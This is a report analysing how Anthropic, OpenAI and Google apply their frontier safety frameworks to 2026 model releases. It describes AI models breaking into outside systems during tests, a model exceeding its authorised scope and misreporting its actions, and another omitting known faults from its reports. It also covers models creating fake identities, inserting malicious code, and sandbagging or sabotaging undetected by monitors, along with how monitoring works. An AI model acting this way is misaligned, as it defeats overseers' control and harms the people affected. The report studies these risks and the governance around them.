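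None of the four covers cyberattacks, and Anthropic states in a footnote that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. Managers responded to a worrying result by giving up a general release, but they did so at their own discretion and could decide differently about the next model without breaking the policy.

To assess a new model, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes the final judgement on how the model changes the company's view of its risks. Anthropic reports on the assessment in the model's system card and in a Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months and covers all of the company's models and its safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy promises only to "work towards" making outside review of the Risk Reports a regular practice.

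Deciding whether Mythos Preview had reached the threshold for automated research depended heavily on judgement. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a single index of capability, and with Mythos Preview the index began to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the acceleration is taken to have started. Anthropic did not think this meant AI had already doubled the pace of progress, mainly because it had interviewed the researchers responsible and traced the gains to human work. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. But research also needs computing power for experiments, and Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly ten times further to double overall progress.

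That reasoning is plausible, but outsiders can't check the most important part of it. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviews are its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research. It was also less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The wording of a threshold can also cause problems. Anthropic accepted in April that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to teams trying to make novel weapons. It argued that the threshold was meant for a much larger jump in capability, and said it would probably revise the text. By August it had updated this threshold and the one for automated research. Revising a threshold after a model has arguably met it would normally count against a company, but Anthropic gave its reason in advance and published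 the tests in which experts had found the model weak at novel approaches, so readers can at least judge the change.

Misuse classifiers are an important part of the safeguards behind these ratings. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists, links the gap to the higher rating for known weapons. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders would probably never have discovered the failure. But nobody at the company noticed it for eleven months, and the earlier rating of "very low" was based on protection that part of the traffic did not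 have.

### METR's reviews of the August Risk Report

The 186-page August Risk Report covers the period to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests. The company also revealed that staff were heavily using Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

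Anthropic's case for a low rating has three main strands, set out as numbered claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026):

1. Limited capability. The models probably lack strong covert abilities, so they would struggle to carry out sabotage without somebody noticing.
2. Alignment. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has failed to detect, is very unlikely. The evidence includes the company's experience with earlier models and its alignment tests.
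3. Safeguards. Monitoring and access limits would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Anthropic is less sure of this where the misalignment is both pervasive and undetected, and rates prevention as only "somewhat likely".

METR examined this case in October. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because limited capability becomes a weaker argument as models improve, and Anthropic was already using a better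 model than Mythos 5. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither. METR made small changes after the company's comments but did not alter any conclusions.

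METR has had much better access since then. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would work as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. They received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the company cannot veto publication of the evaluators' risk analysis.

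Greater access soon led METR to disagree more sharply with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had reported in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, though it was less confident of this than before.

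METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. The public can now rely on an outside body's judgement as well as the company's, but can't check either.

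### Other explanations for the restriction

Some observers suspected that the April announcement was marketing. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive, and may make customers want its successor more. InfoQ (2026) describes an online discussion in which commenters compared Mythos Preview with GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced and then held back over safety concerns.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to suspicions of this kind in an October reply to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies in the interest of AI safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among several steps that had improved safety at substantial commercial cost, and remarked that one could suggest an ulterior motive for any of them. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were costly and sees no nefarious scheme,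 but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

The external tests make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the danger, but they cannot show that it restricted access only for safety, since a real risk can also be good publicity. Repair records from the makers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and other affected software would show how serious the flaws were. It is harder to establish how much Anthropic could have earned from a general release in April. The best evidence would be internal sales forecasts from before the cyber results.

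Anthropic says it limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber capabilities. Scarce computing capacity could also have led to the decision, since the model was expensive and a company that cannot serve everybody has a reason to start with a few large customers. Anthropic's later releases give some support to its own explanation. It kept restricting Mythos 5.1 while selling the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.1, and a computing shortage cannot explain that difference in the way the products' different safeguards can.

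A shortage of computing capacity might still have influenced the decision in April. By September the price had fallen to $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which suggests that the newer models were cheaper to run. Dated records of Anthropic's spare capacity would help clarify the reason for the restriction. The security explanation would be much stronger if the company had enough computers for a general release in April but waited until the safeguards were ready. If the June launch closely followed the arrival of new computers, capacity probably mattered as well.

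The restriction may also have favoured large partners, which could secure their own products and gain experience with a powerful model months before smaller competitors had access to anything similar. Anthropic can point to the open-source partners in Project Glasswing, the rule that limited use to cybersecurity, and its $4 million for open-source security groups. That sum is small beside the $100 million in credits, which partners could spend only on Anthropic's own model. A list of the repaired flaws, with dates and the software affected, would help show whether the partners' head start also protected the public, through repairs to widely shared software, or mainly benefited the partners' own products.

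## OpenAI slows one Astra model and shelves another

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its framework had no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework has one, and in August 2026 the company found that a model called Astra might have reached the highest level. OpenAI slowed the model's development, strengthened its safeguards and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Less than four weeks later, it cancelled the launch of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had done badly in tests of whether it kept to its task and reported honestly on its work.

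### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety framework, tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose abilities that it can measure and that could plausibly lead to severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and must not have been possible with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI treats some other abilities, including deceiving overseers and deliberately underperforming in tests, as research topics without thresholds of their own.

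Each tracked area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. For AI self-improvement, High means the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would, and Critical means fully automated AI research.

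Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could still occur and how well the safeguards work. The group can recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

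The group cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under the framework, nobody outside the company and its board has a vote.

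Besides a competitor clause, the Preparedness Framework contains two provisions on Critical models that mattered in August. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, so it was to halt further development until it had specified them. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act, describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach to the most serious risks, one that may go beyond what the law requires.

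### The pause in work on GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the previous night, after a few days of tests. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

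Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. That could be true only of slowing a model's development, since Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from general release in April. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra.

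OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, shows that Astra's test results were only one cause of the slowdown. During a test in July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and restarted them case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, including some of Astra's training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while staff used smaller runs to check the safeguards and the model's behaviour.

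OpenAI had previously monitored its internal coding agents and main training runs, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. The new system covers all such runs for its stronger models, and every internal use of Astra with tools. It works in four steps:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
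3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless those teams can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause. A model that is good at hacking could do a lot in that time, so OpenAI still depends on isolated test environments to contain it.

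OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches, which would leave roughly a sixth less for the work itself on a fixed computing budget. The company also said the security changes caused "great cost and delays" to its research, without giving a sum. It was also at a competitive disadvantage because rivals did not have to follow. Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

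Political pressure may have contributed. TechSpot notes that Senator Bernie Sanders warned, just over a week before the 18 August announcement, that the Senate might act against companies that did not slow down. Lawmakers were also stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a press report posted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). But Sanders's warning seems to have come a few days after OpenAI's first announcement, so it is unlikely to explain that one. The break-in at Hugging Face is a more important rival explanation. Any company would have had to repair its test environments after such an incident, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks.

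It is unclear whether OpenAI kept to its framework. On a strict reading, a Critical model required OpenAI to halt all development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it stopped only part of the work and wrote the new requirements while the rest continued. However, the Critical rating did not become definite until 1 September, when many of the requirements were already in place. The expected update to the framework is a clearer problem. On 18 August OpenAI still described a revision as future work, and its release announcements of 1 and 3 September do not mention one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered the original framework obsolete for Critical models, which goes further than OpenAI's own statement that it needed to build on and extend beyond the framework.

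### The terms of release

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental ones on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, confirmed the Critical rating and gave the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. On that version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

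In tests led by experts, Astra also built a complete attack on a well-protected browser. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Firefox without the sandbox, so OpenAI's result is closer to what a real attacker would need.

OpenAI argued that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into harmful cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff had also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned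 behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on 3 September. It said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), so it had a strong commercial reason not to wait. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cyber work, and it planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

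The company also monitors every customer task in which Astra uses tools and stops actions that look unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, the user may have to review an action before Astra continues, while a task run through the programming interface stops. This monitoring uses a lot of computing power and will sometimes interrupt harmless work, and OpenAI could have chosen a less demanding measure if it only wanted to look careful.

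Only 27 days separated the first warning from the release. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had not announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot calculate the length of the delay. OpenAI's internal schedules from July would show it.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been expected in ChatGPT and Codex in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The evaluations measured whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it accurately reported its actions.

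Each of these failings makes the other worse. If a model deletes files without permission but says so, the user can restore them and change the instructions. If it doesn't report the deletion, the user may not notice until much later. The risk grows as people hand over longer tasks, and Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be much better at working without human assistance.

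The cancellation of Astra 6.1 is stronger evidence of deployment discipline than the August pause. No new break-in by this model had forced OpenAI to act, and the cancellation came one day before DevDay, its event for software developers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He expects people to dismiss the announcement as publicity, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The decision was easier for OpenAI because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and was already a leading model.

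Jain gave the reasons in public, but the framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, so the safety staff's results stopped the launch only because the leadership accepted them. The framework's possible safeguards for dangerous models include evidence that a model follows instructions and shows little sign of deception, but the framework sets no pass mark for either. Outsiders would need the pass mark and GPT-6.1 Astra's scores to tell a narrow miss from a serious one.

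Jackson also links to a Guardian article of 27 September which, judging by its web address, is about OpenAI halting training of its latest models as reports of rogue agents mounted. The article appeared one day before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra and may concern the same models, or the runs that OpenAI had held back since the summer. The halt should not count as a separate act of restraint without details of which runs stopped, when and for how long. OpenAI gave most of those details for the August pause.

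### How GPT-6.2 Astra came to be released

According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to make later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model as the shelved one, while correcting the behaviour that had prevented its release. GPT-6.2 Astra may be the result of that plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Since GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, the cancellation delayed customers' access to a better Astra model by about two and a half to seven weeks.

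*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI released to reach High for AI self-improvement. The company applied stronger safeguards, and when the model proved easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, it adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for plainly reporting both the High rating and this regression.

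The alignment results were mixed.

| Model | OpenAI's decision | Alignment results compared with an earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released on 3 September after a delay | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting restrictions and staying within its task |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved by 28 September | Worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its task and reporting its actions |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released in November | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports |

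GPT-6.2 Astra thus got worse in an area close to one of the two that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. A user who asks for a working program and isn't told about a known fault has been misled, even if every sentence in the model's report is true. OpenAI may have judged the regression small, or limited to cases where little depended on the report. But it cannot have required every new model to do at least as well as the last one on every measure of honesty. If OpenAI published the results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 side by side, readers could see whether GPT-6.2 improved enough to pass or whether OpenAI relaxed the standard.

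Mowshowitz is also sceptical of the similar scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Its behaviour in ordinary use could therefore have worsened even though the scores stayed level.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the system card, describes the company's current approach, which relies on isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. GPT-6.1 Astra supports that claim, although the company still released five models between 3 September and mid-November: GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, then GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

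### What the tests and monitors missed

OpenAI has not always had its safeguards for internal use in place before staff began using a model. The AI Safety Index reported in July that external testing of one OpenAI model finished only after a period of broad internal deployment. If the testers had found a serious problem, OpenAI's staff and systems would already have been exposed to it.

That disclosure predates GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI introduced new checks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff could not use the model widely as a coding agent until it had passed alignment tests and gone through a period of restricted use. This is an improvement, and it applies when a misaligned model could first do damage. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the new rule would not stop it from using a model widely before outside testers had finished.

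On 28 September, 25 days after the release, the UK AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models, Jackson reports. OpenAI's headline results had not suggested this behaviour. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. It often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

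On 1 September OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of its perfect result in the test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. Both findings can be correct, because a company that trains and tests a model against its last accident may fix that behaviour without fixing the tendency behind it. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the test related to the model's training. It added, correctly, that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability in other settings.

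OpenAI itself found another problem, reporting in the system card that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal anything incriminating in it. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

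Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect because a model can also fail a difficult task for innocent reasons, and a single failure may not look like an attack. It matters for release decisions because a model that hides an ability could appear to fall short of a threshold it has crossed. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so the model could not have avoided that rating this way, but the same behaviour could lead to too low a rating in biology or AI self-improvement.

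Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model holds back during testing, staff should test it in a way that overcomes this, or else assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability. Both remedies work only if someone first suspects the model is holding back.

These results weaken the case OpenAI made in September, which combined evidence of good alignment with monitoring as a second layer of protection. If the alignment tests missed a problem, monitoring might miss it too. But the results do not show that GPT-6 Astra was too dangerous to release. They come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and the monitors may still be good at catching conspicuous actions such as data theft. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

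OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results on the day of the release, since outsiders could hardly have tested its internal monitors. The company says it is still investigating and that the field needs ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning. Mowshowitz sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix the problem.

### Whether a private company should make these decisions

Jackson thinks that OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A company earns more if it has the best model on the market, and its competitors may use any delay to overtake it. OpenAI had also repeatedly failed to keep its models contained during tests. Jackson argues that governments should assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

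The argument for public control is much stronger for releases than for cancellations. Withholding a safe model loses OpenAI money and denies its customers a useful product, but much of the harm from releasing an unsafe one may fall on people who never used it or agreed to the risk. Companies don't need permission to withhold a product, so public control would have mattered more for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models OpenAI judged safe enough to release. OpenAI set the standard for both models and decided that they had met it.

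Government approval would have weaknesses too. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June showed that officials can force a model off the market without publishing their reasons. Regulators would depend on developers for much of their evidence, including tests of whether a model can evade the company's internal monitors. New models arrive every few weeks, so a slow review would delay useful products, while a quick one might add little to the company's own checks.

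OpenAI accepts part of Jackson's case. It has called for international standards on when and how development should slow or stop, and says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards even without government support. Voluntary standards would make it easier to compare companies, but each company would still decide whether to follow them when a launch was at stake.

A more limited reform would give an independent body access to the results before release, and require the company to publish its reasons if it released a model over that body's objection. OpenAI's leadership could still act quickly, including to cancel a model, but it would have had to explain to someone outside the company why GPT-6.2 Astra passed and GPT-6.1 Astra did not.

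## Google DeepMind and Meta: safety frameworks in two large companies

Unlike OpenAI's framework, Google's does not name the people who make the final decision on a release. Meta's leaves that decision to two executives who also set the model's risk level. Google and Meta both earn most of their money from advertising, so they can probably delay a model more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic can.

### Google's capability levels

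Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its first safety framework in May 2024. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest on its website in late July. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that this version came without a press release. Google DeepMind (2025) had explained the previous version in a blog post, and the company added a note about the new version to that post.

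The main capability thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are critical capability levels. To set one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.1 adds tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

| Risk area | Critical capability level | Tracked capability level | Recommended security |
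|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Gives such actors enough help to create a material risk of significant harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | None | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe harm | None | 2+ |
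| AI research: acceleration | Has been used to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates | None | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI abilities, at about the same cost | None | 4 |
| Misalignment | None | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control | No fixed level |

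None of these levels contains a number, whereas OpenAI attaches figures to its definition of severe harm. The level for accelerating AI research also has a timing problem, because it describes something a model has already done. If safeguards depended on a model reaching that level, they would start after the acceleration had begun, so Google needs an earlier warning.

The security levels follow a scheme by RAND, an American research organisation, for protecting model weights against increasingly capable thieves. Level 2+ starts from RAND's second level and adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Level 3 may add controls that prevent one person from gaining access alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights and strengthen data-centre security. Google follows RAND's goals and principles but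 not its list of specific measures, so outsiders would find it hard to check whether a model has level 3 protection.

Google's security recommendation for cyber is open to question. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that had reached the critical level, yet it recommends protection designed mainly against other thieves. It argues that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, and that stronger security would probably slow innovation too much. But defenders need time to repair software, and a theft would not give them the head start that Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners with Mythos Preview. Google does say its actual security may often exceed the recommended level.

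### How an early warning works

Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the framework requires an assessment against these levels. It works roughly as follows:

1. Staff run early-warning evaluations, which test specific ways of causing harm. They try to give the model the tools and computing power that other people might later use with it.
2. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which Google sets a little below the critical level to allow for progress before the next full assessment.
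3. If the model crosses the alert threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards. If the risk is acceptable and the model still looks far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold instead.
4. If the model has reached the critical level, staff write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.
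5. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept that risk, and only then can the release go ahead.

Google's models moved closer to the critical level for cyber over the winter. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached no critical level. Google relied on the same result for Gemini 3 Flash because Flash was less capable. Three months after Gemini 3 Pro's release, Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' documents.

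An alert is useful only if it leads to a change. ConductAtlas reports that Google kept its safeguards active, but Google would have been expected to do that without an alert. To judge whether this one was useful, outsiders would need to know which safeguards Google added and whether it moved the threshold afterwards.

Google can also consider other companies' models when it judges misuse risk. If a rival already offers a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk, since an attacker would choose the rival's model. This reasoning is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful developer sets the safety standard for all of them.

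### Manipulation, misalignment and internal use

Google covered manipulation and misalignment before version 3.1. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as a risk area and describes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Version 3.1 gave misalignment its own tracked level alongside AI research. Google still calls the manipulation level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

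Once a model reaches the tracked level for misalignment, Google periodically assesses the risk based on how the model tends to behave, what it can do and how well the company could contain it. The assessment covers high-risk internal deployment, such as using the model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. If the risk is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra suggest that such monitoring is becoming less reliable.

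For misuse, the framework requires deployment safeguards only when people outside Google get access. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions deal with misuse by its own staff. For misalignment and AI research, the governance function must also approve high-risk internal use, but only if the model has reached one of the levels. The full assessment that would establish this is due only before the first external release. Google says it assesses models throughout development, and it may well test them earlier, but the framework doesn't require it to do so before internal use.

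The timing matters because a model can cause trouble before its release. Models from both Google and Meta entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026.

### Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon

On 30 September 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that a wider rollout would follow soon. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) describes the model as a possible way for Google to catch up after a long gap at the top of its range.

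Google therefore had a strong commercial reason to give everybody access at once, so its decision not to is some evidence of deployment discipline. It is weaker evidence than Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, because Google promised a wider release from the start and has not linked the restriction to a particular test result. A shortage of computing capacity might also explain why Google began with a few partners.

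Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. Google assessed the model in every risk area of its framework, including the tracked levels for weapons and misalignment. Outside testers examined it for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks. The report also covers how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks and whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms in them.

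Google found that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from start to finish. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. By that finding, the model is below the critical level for acceleration. Like Anthropic's similar conclusion in August, this one has the weakness of depending heavily on what a company knows about its own research. METR's later work at Anthropic showed that outsiders with good access can disagree about how close a model is to such a threshold.

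The cyber result matters most for the release decision, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had already set off the alert in February. Starting with cybersecurity partners was a sensible precaution whether or not Argon had reached the critical level. Google may restrict a model at any level, so the partner release does not by itself show whether Argon had reached the critical one. It also does not show that Google would have waited if the partners had found a serious problem.

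Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, four weeks after Argon. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) calls it the company's strongest model and highlights its cybersecurity abilities. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), from The Culled Criterion, whose staff write with AI assistance, reports that only trusted defenders could use the model and that Google measured its published cyber scores with the guardrails off. Such scores are a good guide to what a thief could do with the weights, but customers can learn little from them about the product they would receive.

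A new version of a model needs another full assessment if it has gained abilities that could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Carbon very likely has, at least in cyber. But the framework lets Google skip the assessment for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. Google could therefore have given Carbon to a small group of defenders without completing a full assessment, though there is no evidence that it did. The exception has a practical purpose, since defenders may need early access, but it also means that the most dangerous version of a model could reach outsiders before the tests meant to measure the danger.

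### When Google publishes its safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the American government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google had described the model as its most capable yet, so outsiders would especially want a report on it.

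Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), available by 9 May, explained that the company published a detailed technical report once for each family of models, and that the next would follow when the 2.5 series became generally available. Under this policy, Google could let the public use a model labelled "preview" for weeks or months before it had to publish a detailed account of the risks.

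Google has since become faster, at least for models it releases widely.

| Model | Release | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | No card on 9 April; card available by 9 May |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card dated the same day; framework report the same month |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Card dated 19 February |
| Gemini 4 Argon | To partners on 30 September 2026 | Safety report in October; card dated 13 October |
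| Gemini 4 Carbon | Announced on 28 October 2026 | No card listed on 23 November |

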